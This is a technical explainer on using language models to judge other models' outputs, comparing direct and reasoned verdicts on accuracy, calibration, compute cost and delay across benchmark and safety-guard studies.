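# Language models as judges of other models' outputs: direct verdicts, reasoned verdicts and how far to trust them

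## What does it mean for a language model to judge another model's output?

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having one large language model (the judge) assess a text that another model produced (the candidate). The judge receives instructions in ordinary language, usually with the question that the candidate answers, and returns a verdict. Developers can switch the same judge from assessing news summaries to assessing computer code by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model.

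Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked two small models to explain what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then to give three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, gave three variations on "increasing the money supply" (answer A). Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on it, wrote three short paragraphs about interest rates, inflation and employment (answer B). A judge can assess these answers in at least four ways.

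| Format | What the judge receives with the question | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label | Answer B, and "Is this answer acceptable?" | Yes |
| Score | Answer B, and a scale from 1 to 9 | 7 |
| Choice | Answers A and B, and "Which is better?" | B |
| Choice after reasoning | Answers A and B, and an instruction to compare them in writing first | A paragraph that finds A repetitive and B relevant and detailed, then B |

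The first three outputs are invented for illustration. The paragraph in the last row condenses what GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote about the pair.

The first three rows show direct verdicts, which the judge gives at once. The last shows a reasoned verdict, and the text before it is the reasoning trace. Any of the formats can be used for either kind of verdict, so a score or a yes/no label can also follow a page of reasoning. A rationale is an explanation that the judge writes with or after its verdict. Because a model writes from left to right, a trace can influence the verdict that follows it, but an explanation can't change a verdict already written. A trace is faithful if it describes what actually determined the verdict, and coming before the verdict doesn't guarantee that.

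In its paragraph about the bond question, GPT-4 reached the right verdict, but part of its reasoning was wrong. Answer B included the claim that Federal Reserve bond purchases may push mortgage and loan rates up, when they normally push rates down, and GPT-4 still called the answer accurate. B was plainly the better of the two answers despite the error.

Zheng and colleagues point out that when a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each answer on its own avoids this problem, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when a developer replaces the judge. Where a correct solution exists, a third option is to show it to the judge as a reference.

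### Why developers use judges, and where

The alternative to a model judge is usually a person, and people are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to 80 questions. The labellers cast about 3,000 votes, and adding a seventh model would have required new ones.

Older automatic measures take little compute but are crude. BLEU and ROUGE, the best known, count the words and phrases that a candidate shares with a reference text. "The committee approved the plan" shares four of its five words with "The committee rejected the plan" and none with "Members voted it through". *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared ROUGE with its own GPT-4 judge on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and 0 means no relation, three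 versions of ROUGE had average rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.21, and the GPT-4 judge reached 0.51.

The early figures for chatbot answers looked stronger. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 85% of comparisons and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, and with GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts. GPT-4 did about as well as a second human on either count, but the second pair of figures gives a better idea of how much disagreement there was.

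Judges now have three main uses. In benchmarks, they grade the answers of competing models. In training, their scores serve as rewards. A model writes several answers, the judge scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. After training, the judge can also pick the best of several answers by scoring them in the same way. In moderation, judges called guards screen a chatbot's traffic by labeling prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

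### How a verdict becomes a number

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model processes all the text so far, including its own earlier output, and its output layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A token probability is the probability assigned to one particular next token, such as "yes".

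A direct verdict takes one or a few such steps. A reasoned verdict may come after several hundred, and the probabilities of each possible verdict then depend on what the trace happens to contain.

Suppose a judge must answer "yes" or "no", and that "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" a probability of 0.20. The remaining 0.20 lies on tokens that are not verdicts at all, such as "The" or a line break. The usual score leaves them out:

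score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

The output layer first gives each token a raw number z, its logit, and the token's probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. That sum cancels in the formula's ratio, leaving 1 / (1 + e^−(z_yes − z_no)), so the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. Two candidates may both get a printed "yes" while one scores 0.97 and the other 0.55, and a developer who keeps only the word loses that difference.

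The same idea works for a scale. Liu and colleagues found two faults in printed scores: one digit tended to dominate, often 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. Their remedy was to weight each possible score by its probability and add up the results. On a scale from 1 to 9 this gives

mean score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

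*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of two versions of a short story scored from 1 to 5. The most probable score is 5 for both, but the means weighted by probability are 3.84 and 3.31, which breaks the tie. Calculating these means requires token probabilities. GPT-4 did not provide them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues had it score each text 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead.

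### Thresholds and errors

A score turns into a decision once somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the judge's output counts as a "yes". Imagine a guard that has scored 100 responses for how likely each is to be unsafe. Human reviewers then find that 20 of them truly are. (The numbers are made up.)

| Guard's score for "unsafe" | Responses | Truly unsafe | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
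| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the guard flags the 20 responses in the top two rows. Its recall, the share of bad responses that it flags, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that it flags, is 6 out of 80, or 7.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 adds the third row, which raises recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 27.5%. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to miss a bad response compared with blocking an acceptable one.

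The false-positive rate is easy to misread because acceptable responses are much more common than unsafe ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags only 7.5% of acceptable responses, but 6 of its 20 flags (30%) are wrong.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, so about 80% of verdicts given at 80% confidence should be right. In the top row of the table, the guard is well calibrated, since 9 of the 10 responses with a score of 0.9 are unsafe. In the second row it is not, since a score of 0.7 implies 7 unsafe responses and there are only 5. The guard still ranks the responses sensibly despite this poor calibration, because the share of unsafe ones falls from row to row.

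### The early judges, and the evidence for reasoning

MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced in June 2023, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 grades a model's answer to each question and each follow-up out of 10, and the model's score is the average of the 160 grades. In 2025, Wang and colleagues described judging with language models as standard practice.

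The early papers also assumed, on thin evidence, that a judge does better when it reasons. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps, had helped with mathematics problems, so it was natural to expect it to help with judging. Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on ten mathematics questions, each with the two answers in both orders, which makes 20 judgements. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it also saw its own separately written solution as a reference. The improvement is large, but the sample is tiny. The test also didn't cleanly compare direct and reasoned verdicts, because GPT-4's ordinary judgements in that study already came with an explanation. The second prompt added an attempt at the problem, and in many cases that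 attempt repeated the mistake in the answer being judged.

G-Eval's "chain of thought" was a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote for each criterion, such as "read the summary and compare it to the news article". Liu and colleagues pasted that list into the prompt for every candidate and ended the prompt with a form for scores only. In the terms used here, the scores are direct verdicts with longer instructions. The steps raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.500 to 0.514.

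Two papers from autumn 2023 looked at such steps again, and neither found a consistent gain. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.523 on the same summaries with and without them. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, used the cheaper ChatGPT and found that the steps helped on three qualities of a summary and hurt on the fourth, fluency.

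Asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings helped in Chiang and Lee's tests. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 when the prompt demanded a bare score to 0.64 when ChatGPT analysed the summary before rating it. The analysis can't account for all of this gain, because the correlation was still 0.56 when ChatGPT gave the rating first and explained it afterwards. Simply removing the demand for a bare score raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.46, even though ChatGPT still mostly printed a single number. Chiang and Lee suspect that having to explain a rating steers the model towards ratings that are easier to justify. Much of the gain, then, came from the wording of the prompt. In 2025, Wang and colleagues called the evidence from Zheng and colleagues "preliminary".

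Safety classifiers have given direct verdicts from the start. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house testers had labelled, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them, and kept the rest for evaluation. The model's input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. The first token of the model's output is always "safe" or "unsafe", and that token's probability is the score. The codes of any violated categories follow on a second line, so they can't affect the score.

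### Test sets for judges, and judges trained to reason

To test a judge, researchers need items whose correct verdict is known. Two collections of such items, both from 2024, appear often in later work.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. Of these, 358 are ordinary chat, 456 are harder chat with trick questions and subtly wrong answers, 740 test safety, and 1,431 test reasoning in mathematics and computer code. Some safety items favor refusing a dangerous request, while others favor answering a harmless one that contains an alarming word. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues built the collection for reward models, which output a single number for the quality of a text and are in effect direct judges. A model wins an item when it gives the chosen answer the higher number, so guessing yields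 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. It contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most of them, the judge must find the one right answer among four, so a random guess is right 25% of the time.

*JudgeBench* is smaller and tests only correctness. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built it by having GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and keeping those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each of the 350 resulting pairs has one correct and one incorrect answer, both in the same model's style, with 154 pairs on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. GPT-4o, asked for a direct verdict, scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better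 than random guessing. This slightly understates the result, because a judge that guessed at random would have to be right in both orders and would score 25%.

Judges trained specifically to reason followed in 2025. According to *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), developers first prompted judges to reason, then fine-tuned them on better examples of reasoning, and then turned to reinforcement learning. *J1* trained its own judges on 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was known to be worse, for instance because a model had written it in reply to a distorted version of the user's request. The judge was rewarded for reaching the right verdict, whatever its reasoning trace contained. During training, it began to list criteria and write its own reference answers in its traces. *JudgeLRM* (2025) had applied reinforcement learning to small judges a month earlier, and *Incentivizing Agentic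 Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added the ability to write and run code before the verdict.

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published a more controlled comparison, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges from one model family, Qwen3, on the verdicts of the same larger judge. Some learned to output a score from 0 to 9 directly and others to reason first. The researchers then used the probability-weighted mean of each judge's scores as the reward for training other models. The largest direct judge has 14 billion parameters and the largest reasoning judge has 8 billion, because reasoning judges take more compute to train and run.

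## How much faster and cheaper is a verdict given without reasoning?

The advantage of a direct verdict depends on whether one measures arithmetic or time. A judge that writes 300 tokens of reasoning may do 1.3 times as much arithmetic as one that answers at once, but take 75 times as long. Language models process input tokens in parallel but generate output tokens one at a time, and published comparisons disagree largely because they count these two phases differently.

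### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A judge processes all the tokens of its prompt in parallel, in a phase called prefill, and a one-token verdict is ready when that phase ends. Each further token it generates takes another step, because each token depends on the ones before it.

The simplest way to generate text is to process the whole text again for every new token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that working systems avoid this by caching some of the numbers computed for each earlier token. The model then processes only the new token, using the cached numbers for the earlier ones. Writing a token this way takes about as much arithmetic as reading one, roughly two operations per parameter.

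The time is another matter. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. In reading, one fetch serves the whole prompt, but in writing it serves a single token per request, and the chip spends most of the step waiting for memory. On Google's TPU v5e chip, calculation becomes the bottleneck only when about 240 tokens pass through the weights together. Most prompts are longer than that, but writing would need 240 requests at the same moment. When there are few requests, the shortest possible step is

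step time = (number of requests × cache size + size of the weights) / memory bandwidth

For example, a judge with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, running on a chip as fast as the TPU v5e, needs 16 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token prompt, which takes about 0.08 seconds at full speed. For each token the judge writes, the chip must fetch 16 GB of weights, which takes 20 milliseconds (ms) at 810 GB per second.

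| | Direct verdict | Reasoned verdict, 300-token trace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (operations) | 16 trillion | 20.8 trillion | 1.3 |
| Steps after reading | 0 | 300 | – |
| Time | 0.08 s | 6.08 s | about 75 |

These are ideal figures, and real systems are slower in both phases. A step of 20 ms is also realistic for larger models on faster chips. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates 24 ms per token for a model that fills the 80 GB memory of an Nvidia H100. It also finds that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, can double the speed. The example would still need 3 seconds of writing. A trace of 3,000 tokens would take a minute at 20 ms per token and require four times the arithmetic of the direct verdict.

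### Three designs that avoid writing

The first design keeps the same judge model and reads the probability of one token. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), for example, shows the judge six worked examples and then asks whether a statement is correct (A) or incorrect (B). The score is the same ratio as for "yes" and "no", computed with "A" and "B". This works with any model whose token probabilities the developer can see. The judge doesn't have to write anything, but it still has to process the whole prompt, so a large judge remains fairly expensive to run.

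A small encoder also reduces the compute needed to read the text. An encoder is a language model that turns text into numbers instead of generating more text. It represents each token using the words before and after it, whereas a model that generates text uses only the words before it. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, built a guard called LeanGuard from an encoder with 395 million parameters. The encoder condenses the whole conversation into one list of numbers, h. Three classification heads then use h to judge whether the request was harmful, whether the assistant complied, and whether the response was harmful. Each head multiplies h by a small table of weights, W, to get one score per label, and picks the label with the higher score. One pass over at most 512 tokens gives all three verdicts.

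The same design can grade answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with 210 million parameters to decide whether a candidate matches a reference answer. It takes about 200 ms per answer on the CPU of an Apple M1 laptop. Training took about 20 GPU-hours on a million examples labelled by a larger model. Training fixes the questions an encoder can answer, so a developer who wants new criteria must collect labels and train it again, while a general judge needs only a new prompt.

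The cheapest design adds almost no model of its own. While a chatbot reads a request and writes its response, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds them up. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the probability that an exchange is harmful, judged at token t, as

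p = 1 / (1 + e^−(W · a + b))

where a stands for the activations at that token, and W and b are the learned weights and a constant. They train the probe on averages over several consecutive tokens, so that one odd token doesn't flag a whole response.

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached more elaborate probes to Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. These probes summarise the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers, without a second model call. The simplest probe adds about 3,000 parameters and the largest adds 35 million, while most of the separate guard models in their comparison have 7 or 8 billion.

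Even a separate guard that gives direct verdicts can add noticeably to the computation required. Cunningham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put the computational overhead of the company's earlier classifiers at 23%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says Google uses probes because running another language model on every request is expensive. But a probe works only with the model it was trained on, and its developers need access to that model's activations. To judge text from elsewhere, they would have to run it through that model first, which would remove most of the saving.

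### Why published ratios disagree

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that judging with reasoning takes less than twice as much computation as judging without it. Na reports that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than a reasoning guard. Both figures are theoretical counts of operations, not measured times.

Jayarao and colleagues tested small Qwen3 models, which can run with a "thinking" mode on or off. For a prompt of L tokens and an output of T tokens, they count

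reading = N × [(4 + 2r) × L × d² + 2d × L²]

writing = N × [(4 + 2r) × T × d² + 2d × (L × T + T(T − 1)/2)]

Here N is the number of layers, d is the width of the model, and r is the factor by which each layer temporarily widens its data. The first term in each line covers each token's pass through the weights, and the second covers its comparison with other tokens. The formula assumes a cache, so each token passes through the weights only once. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a trace of 300, it gives a ratio between 1.30 and 1.35 whatever the model's dimensions.

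Na instead multiplies the computation for one full pass over the input by the number of written tokens plus one, and then by the ratio of the models' sizes. The reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-1B, has 1.24 billion parameters, 3.1 times as many as LeanGuard. With a trace of 100 tokens, the formula gives 101 × 3.1, a little over 300, which Na describes as two orders of magnitude. A system with a cache processes the input once and then only each new token. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GuardReasoner-1B writes 279 tokens per verdict on average. With a cache, its computation for a 512-token input is then (512 + 279) / 512 × 3.1, or about 5 times LeanGuard's, and for a 100-token input about 12 times. Na's factor of 100 is a better guide to the number of steps that must run in sequence, and so to delay, than to computation.

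Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use another convention. They multiply twice the model's size by the number of tokens it writes, and leave out the tokens it reads. The conventions produce very different ratios for the illustrative judge above when the same model gives both verdicts.

| What is counted | Where | Reasoned verdict relative to direct |
|---|---|---|
| Each token once | Jayarao and colleagues | 1.3 |
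| The full input again for every written token | Na | 301 |
| Written tokens only | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | 301 |
| Time, one request at a time | Example above | about 75 |

The Qwen3 ratio is also low because the baseline isn't strictly a direct verdict. With thinking off, the 4-billion-parameter model used 18% to 30% as much computation for output as for input. A bare label after a prompt of several hundred tokens would use only about 1% as much. The model was evidently writing something else as well, probably a short explanation.

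The average ratio for this model was 1.8, ranging from 1.5 on ordinary chat to 2.5 on mathematics and code. Without the baseline's output, the average would be about 2.3 and the highest ratio 3.2. The difference in delay would be larger still. With thinking on, the model's output took about four to seven times as much arithmetic as with thinking off, and the time spent writing should grow by roughly the same factor. (The paper lists identical input costs for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can't be right, so only the ratios are usable.)

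Counting operations also makes adding worked examples to the prompt, an alternative to reasoning, look worse than it is. Seven examples took 8.2 times as many operations as the baseline, far more than thinking did. But examples only lengthen the prompt, which the model processes quickly, and a system that puts the same examples before every item can cache them and reuse the cache across calls.

### What the delay is in practice

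Liu, Li and colleagues timed guards on the same benchmarks, processing eight inputs at a time. Their system, REALGUARD, replaces the written reasoning with internal steps. At each step, the model feeds its last list of activations back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. It stops when the probability of an end-of-reasoning marker exceeds 0.7, or after six steps. The 8-billion-parameter version takes 1.6 steps on average, while GuardReasoner-8B, the model its training started from, writes 269 tokens of reasoning.

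| Guard | Order of work | Tokens written | Time per input (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | Label only | 3 | 29 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Labels only | 12 | 64 |
| Direct control, 8B | Labels only | 15 | 68 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Labels only | 54 | 244 |
| REALGUARD-8B | Internal steps, then labels | 15 | 57 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | Label, then optional explanation | 1 + 235 | 34 + 1,159 |
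| ThinkGuard-8B | Labels, then optional explanation | 7 + 433 | 38 + 1,453 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Trace, then labels | 285 | 792 |

The fairest comparison is between GuardReasoner and the direct control, which Liu, Li and colleagues trained from the same starting model to give only labels. GuardReasoner takes 12 times as long at 8 billion parameters and 14 times as long at 1 billion. That is well below the factor of 75 in the worked example, partly because the direct control still generates 15 tokens to state three labels in a fixed format. The direct guards in the study take between 29 and 244 ms, and the slowest generates the most tokens. A developer who reads the verdict from one token's probability can avoid most of this delay.

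REALGUARD is about 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner and no slower than the direct control. Its few internal steps add too little time to detect among the other differences between the runs.

Guards that label first give a verdict as quickly as direct guards, because they write no reasoning before it. The explanation takes more than a second, but an operator can skip it. On average, ThinkGuard is faster than GuardReasoner as long as the operator asks for explanations of fewer than about half of the verdicts.

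The times in the table probably understate how long a single user would wait. GuardReasoner-8B generates 285 tokens in 792 ms, or 2.8 ms per token, but an H100 would need almost 5 ms for each token just to fetch the weights of a model this size at two bytes per parameter. The figures are probably the time for a batch of eight divided by eight. If so, a user would wait about 6 seconds for GuardReasoner and half a second for REALGUARD, but the ratios between the guards would stay the same.

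### When the delay matters

Delay matters most when a guard screens a live conversation, since the user can't safely see a response before the guard has cleared it. The guard may also have to judge the same response many times. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers, for example, check the text in small batches as the chatbot writes it. If a guard checked a response at ten points and spent 6 seconds writing a trace each time, it would add a minute of delay. A probe can produce a score at every token as the activations appear. Meyoyan and Del Corro point out that when a probe flags a request, the system can stop before the user has seen any of the response. Na adds the case of a robot, whose guard must answer within one cycle of the control system.

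When a benchmark runs overnight, nobody is waiting for any particular verdict, so the developer can process many items at once. This batching saves time because each fetch of the weights serves every item in the batch. How To Scale Your Model gives theoretical figures for a 13-billion-parameter model with a compact cache on eight TPU v5e chips. The model writes 240 tokens per second when it handles one request at a time, and 3,757 per second in total when it handles 64 together. At those rates, a judge would take about three and a half hours to write 10,000 traces of 300 tokens one by one, and 13 minutes in batches of 64, although each trace would take 5.1 seconds instead of 1.3.

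Batching therefore brings the relative cost of a reasoned verdict closer to the 1.3 that the arithmetic suggests. It doesn't reach 1.3 because the chip must fetch each request's cache separately. Batching also doesn't shorten the wait for the user. imec's *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian research centre, describes this as a tension between the system's total output and the delay for each user.

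Developers who use a judge model through a provider usually pay by the token, and pay more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. If a written token costs five times as much, a 300-token reasoning trace makes a verdict on a 1,000-token prompt 2.5 times as expensive. On a 200-token prompt, the same trace makes the verdict about 8 times as expensive, because the verdict without reasoning costs less to begin with. A 3,000-token trace on the 1,000-token prompt makes it 16 times as expensive. Batching by the provider lowers the developer's bill only if the provider passes on the saving.

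## When does reasoning make a verdict more accurate?

Reasoning improves accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Small judges gain about 20 percentage points from reasoning when they compare answers in mathematics and code. On standard safety labels, guard models trained with reasoning traces usually score within about a point of those trained without them.

The judge writes its trace from the same prompt, so the trace contains no new information about the candidate, but it can make the verdict easier to compute, as Na points out. Suppose a candidate claims that 17 × 24 = 418. A judge that answers at once has to find the error in a single pass through its layers, whereas one that reasons can write down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, add them to get 408, and see the error. A judge needs no such working to spot an insult in a chatbot's reply. Reasoning should therefore help most when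 the judge needs intermediate results to decide. Much, but not all, of the evidence fits this explanation.

### Comparing two answers

Jayarao and colleagues ran their Qwen3 judges on RewardBench and showed each pair of answers in both orders. With thinking switched off, they also gave the judges other kinds of help. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter judge in percent.

| Setting | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Mathematics and code | Average |
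|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Off, three verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Off, seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Off, written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| Off, reference answer from a stronger model | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| Thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

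Thinking raised the average by about 10 points at all three model sizes. Combining three verdicts took more computation than thinking did but gained less than a point, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Repeating a verdict can average out random errors, but a judge that can't follow a calculation will tend to get it wrong every time.

Safety is the exception, where the rubric beat thinking by almost 8 points at 4 billion parameters and by 13 at 1.7 billion. The rubric describes a correct refusal and penalises refusals of harmless requests. The judge can't deduce conventions like these from the two answers, however long it reasons. Jayarao and colleagues write that rubrics beat thinking on safety at every size, but the accuracy of their smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 47.8% to 44.0% with the rubric. Even with thinking, that judge scored below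 50% on both safety and harder chat, which is worse than guessing.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without reasoning, on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. For each subject, they plotted the change in accuracy against the extra tokens used. On all three benchmarks, mathematics and code showed the largest gains per extra token. Safety and knowledge questions showed small gains and sometimes losses. The result for knowledge is plausible because a judge that doesn't know a fact can rarely work it out by writing more.

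Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and describe three patterns. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check steps or weigh several criteria. It made no difference when the better answer was obvious, as with short factual questions. It did harm when the judge widened the question to include irrelevant considerations. For instance, a judge might mark down a correct one-word answer because it lacks background that nobody asked for. Because these examples were selected, they don't show how common each pattern is. Disagreements between direct and reasoned verdicts also became less useful as the models grew, since the larger judges were already more accurate without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used the disagreements to train a router that chooses between a direct and a reasoned verdict for each item.

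Thinking also made the Qwen3 judges harder to sway. Jayarao and colleagues added cues to 1,000 RewardBench items, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers, or a sentence about an answer's author volunteering at an animal shelter. They measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdict stayed the same.

| Change to the item | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|
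| Order of the answers reversed | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Author named as a known model or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Author's demographic group mentioned | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Most of this improvement, like the gain in accuracy, came from mathematics and code. With thinking on, consistency under reversed answer order rose from 76.4% to 96.4% in those subjects, while on ordinary chat it stayed at 95.3%. A judge that can verify an answer has less need to rely on the answer's position or author. On harder chat, however, naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than with it off.

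### When the judge already has the answer

In mathematics, the gain from reasoning can disappear if the judge sees the correct solution. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 small judges in two settings. For a quick verdict, the judge had 10 tokens and was told to look only at the final answer. For a reasoned verdict, it had up to 8,192 tokens and worked step by step. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting on solutions by two other models. A program decided which solutions were right by comparing final answers.

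On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges did better with the quick verdict, typically by 2 to 7 points. The prompt already contained the right answer, so this doesn't contradict the Qwen3 results. To reject 418 as the product of 17 and 24, for example, the judge only had to compare it with the 408 in the prompt. Reasoning may even have lowered accuracy here, because a judge that reads the whole solution may reject one with a flawed step and a correct final answer, which the program counts as an error.

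On general questions, 8 of 13 judges did better with reasoning, which is harder to explain. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues suggest that common-sense questions are hard to settle in ten tokens, but the judge was given the right answer to these questions too, so it shouldn't have needed to settle them. Perhaps it needed a few words to work out which option a rambling solution had chosen.

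Averaged over all subjects, the weakest judges gained most from reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 43.2% to 65.5%, while that of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and the best judge in the test, fell from 89.6% to 87.2%. But size does not reliably predict the gain, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained 9 points and the 3-billion-parameter version lost slightly.

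Even with a reference solution, a judge can't grade a proof by matching alone, because a valid proof can take a different route. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges Olympiad problems, reference solutions and candidate proofs, and measured how often their pass or fail decisions matched human experts' decisions. At its default setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs, for a total of $7.07. High reasoning effort raised the cost to $28.61, but agreement was still 84.0%.

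By contrast, the agreement of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.72 to 0.84 with more reasoning, on another sample of 200 proofs. About 30% of the proofs in the validation sample deserved to pass, so a judge that failed every proof would have scored 0.715. GPT-OSS was therefore probably of little use as a grader at its lower reasoning setting, but more reasoning made it as good as far more expensive models.

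Gemini reasoned at both settings, writing about 2,400 tokens per proof at the default and 10,400 at high effort. Grayzel's result therefore shows no measurable gain from the extra 8,000 tokens, but it doesn't measure the effect of the first 2,400. With 200 proofs, each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the comparison could also have missed a small gain.

### How much reasoning, and about what

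Some of the remaining results use F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of a judge's flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The imaginary guard from the first section has 70% precision and 70% recall at a threshold of 0.5, so its F1 is 70. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises recall but reduces precision to 45%, and F1 falls to 60.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested the effect of reasoning effort on a much harder judging task. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judged records of AI agents operating a computer, often over hundreds of steps, with a screenshot for each step. For every step, the judge had to say which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. The table gives the average F1 for these four questions,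 measured against human labels and counting "yes" and "no" equally.

| Reasoning effort | Sol (large) | Terra (medium) | Luna (small) | Total cost with Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.0 | $189 |
| Low | 78.4 | 75.6 | 70.6 | $193 |
| Medium | 80.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 | $199 |
| High | 81.5 | 77.1 | 72.9 | $206 |
| Extra high | 82.0 | 79.3 | 74.5 | $220 |
| Maximum | 82.0 | 80.9 | 75.7 | $250 |

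Reasoning helped all three judges at the highest effort settings, but a little reasoning was sometimes worse than none. Terra needed extra-high effort to beat its direct verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect that a tight limit cuts the model's reasoning short, which doesn't affect direct verdicts. Even at maximum effort, the best judge scored well below the human annotators' 95.4.

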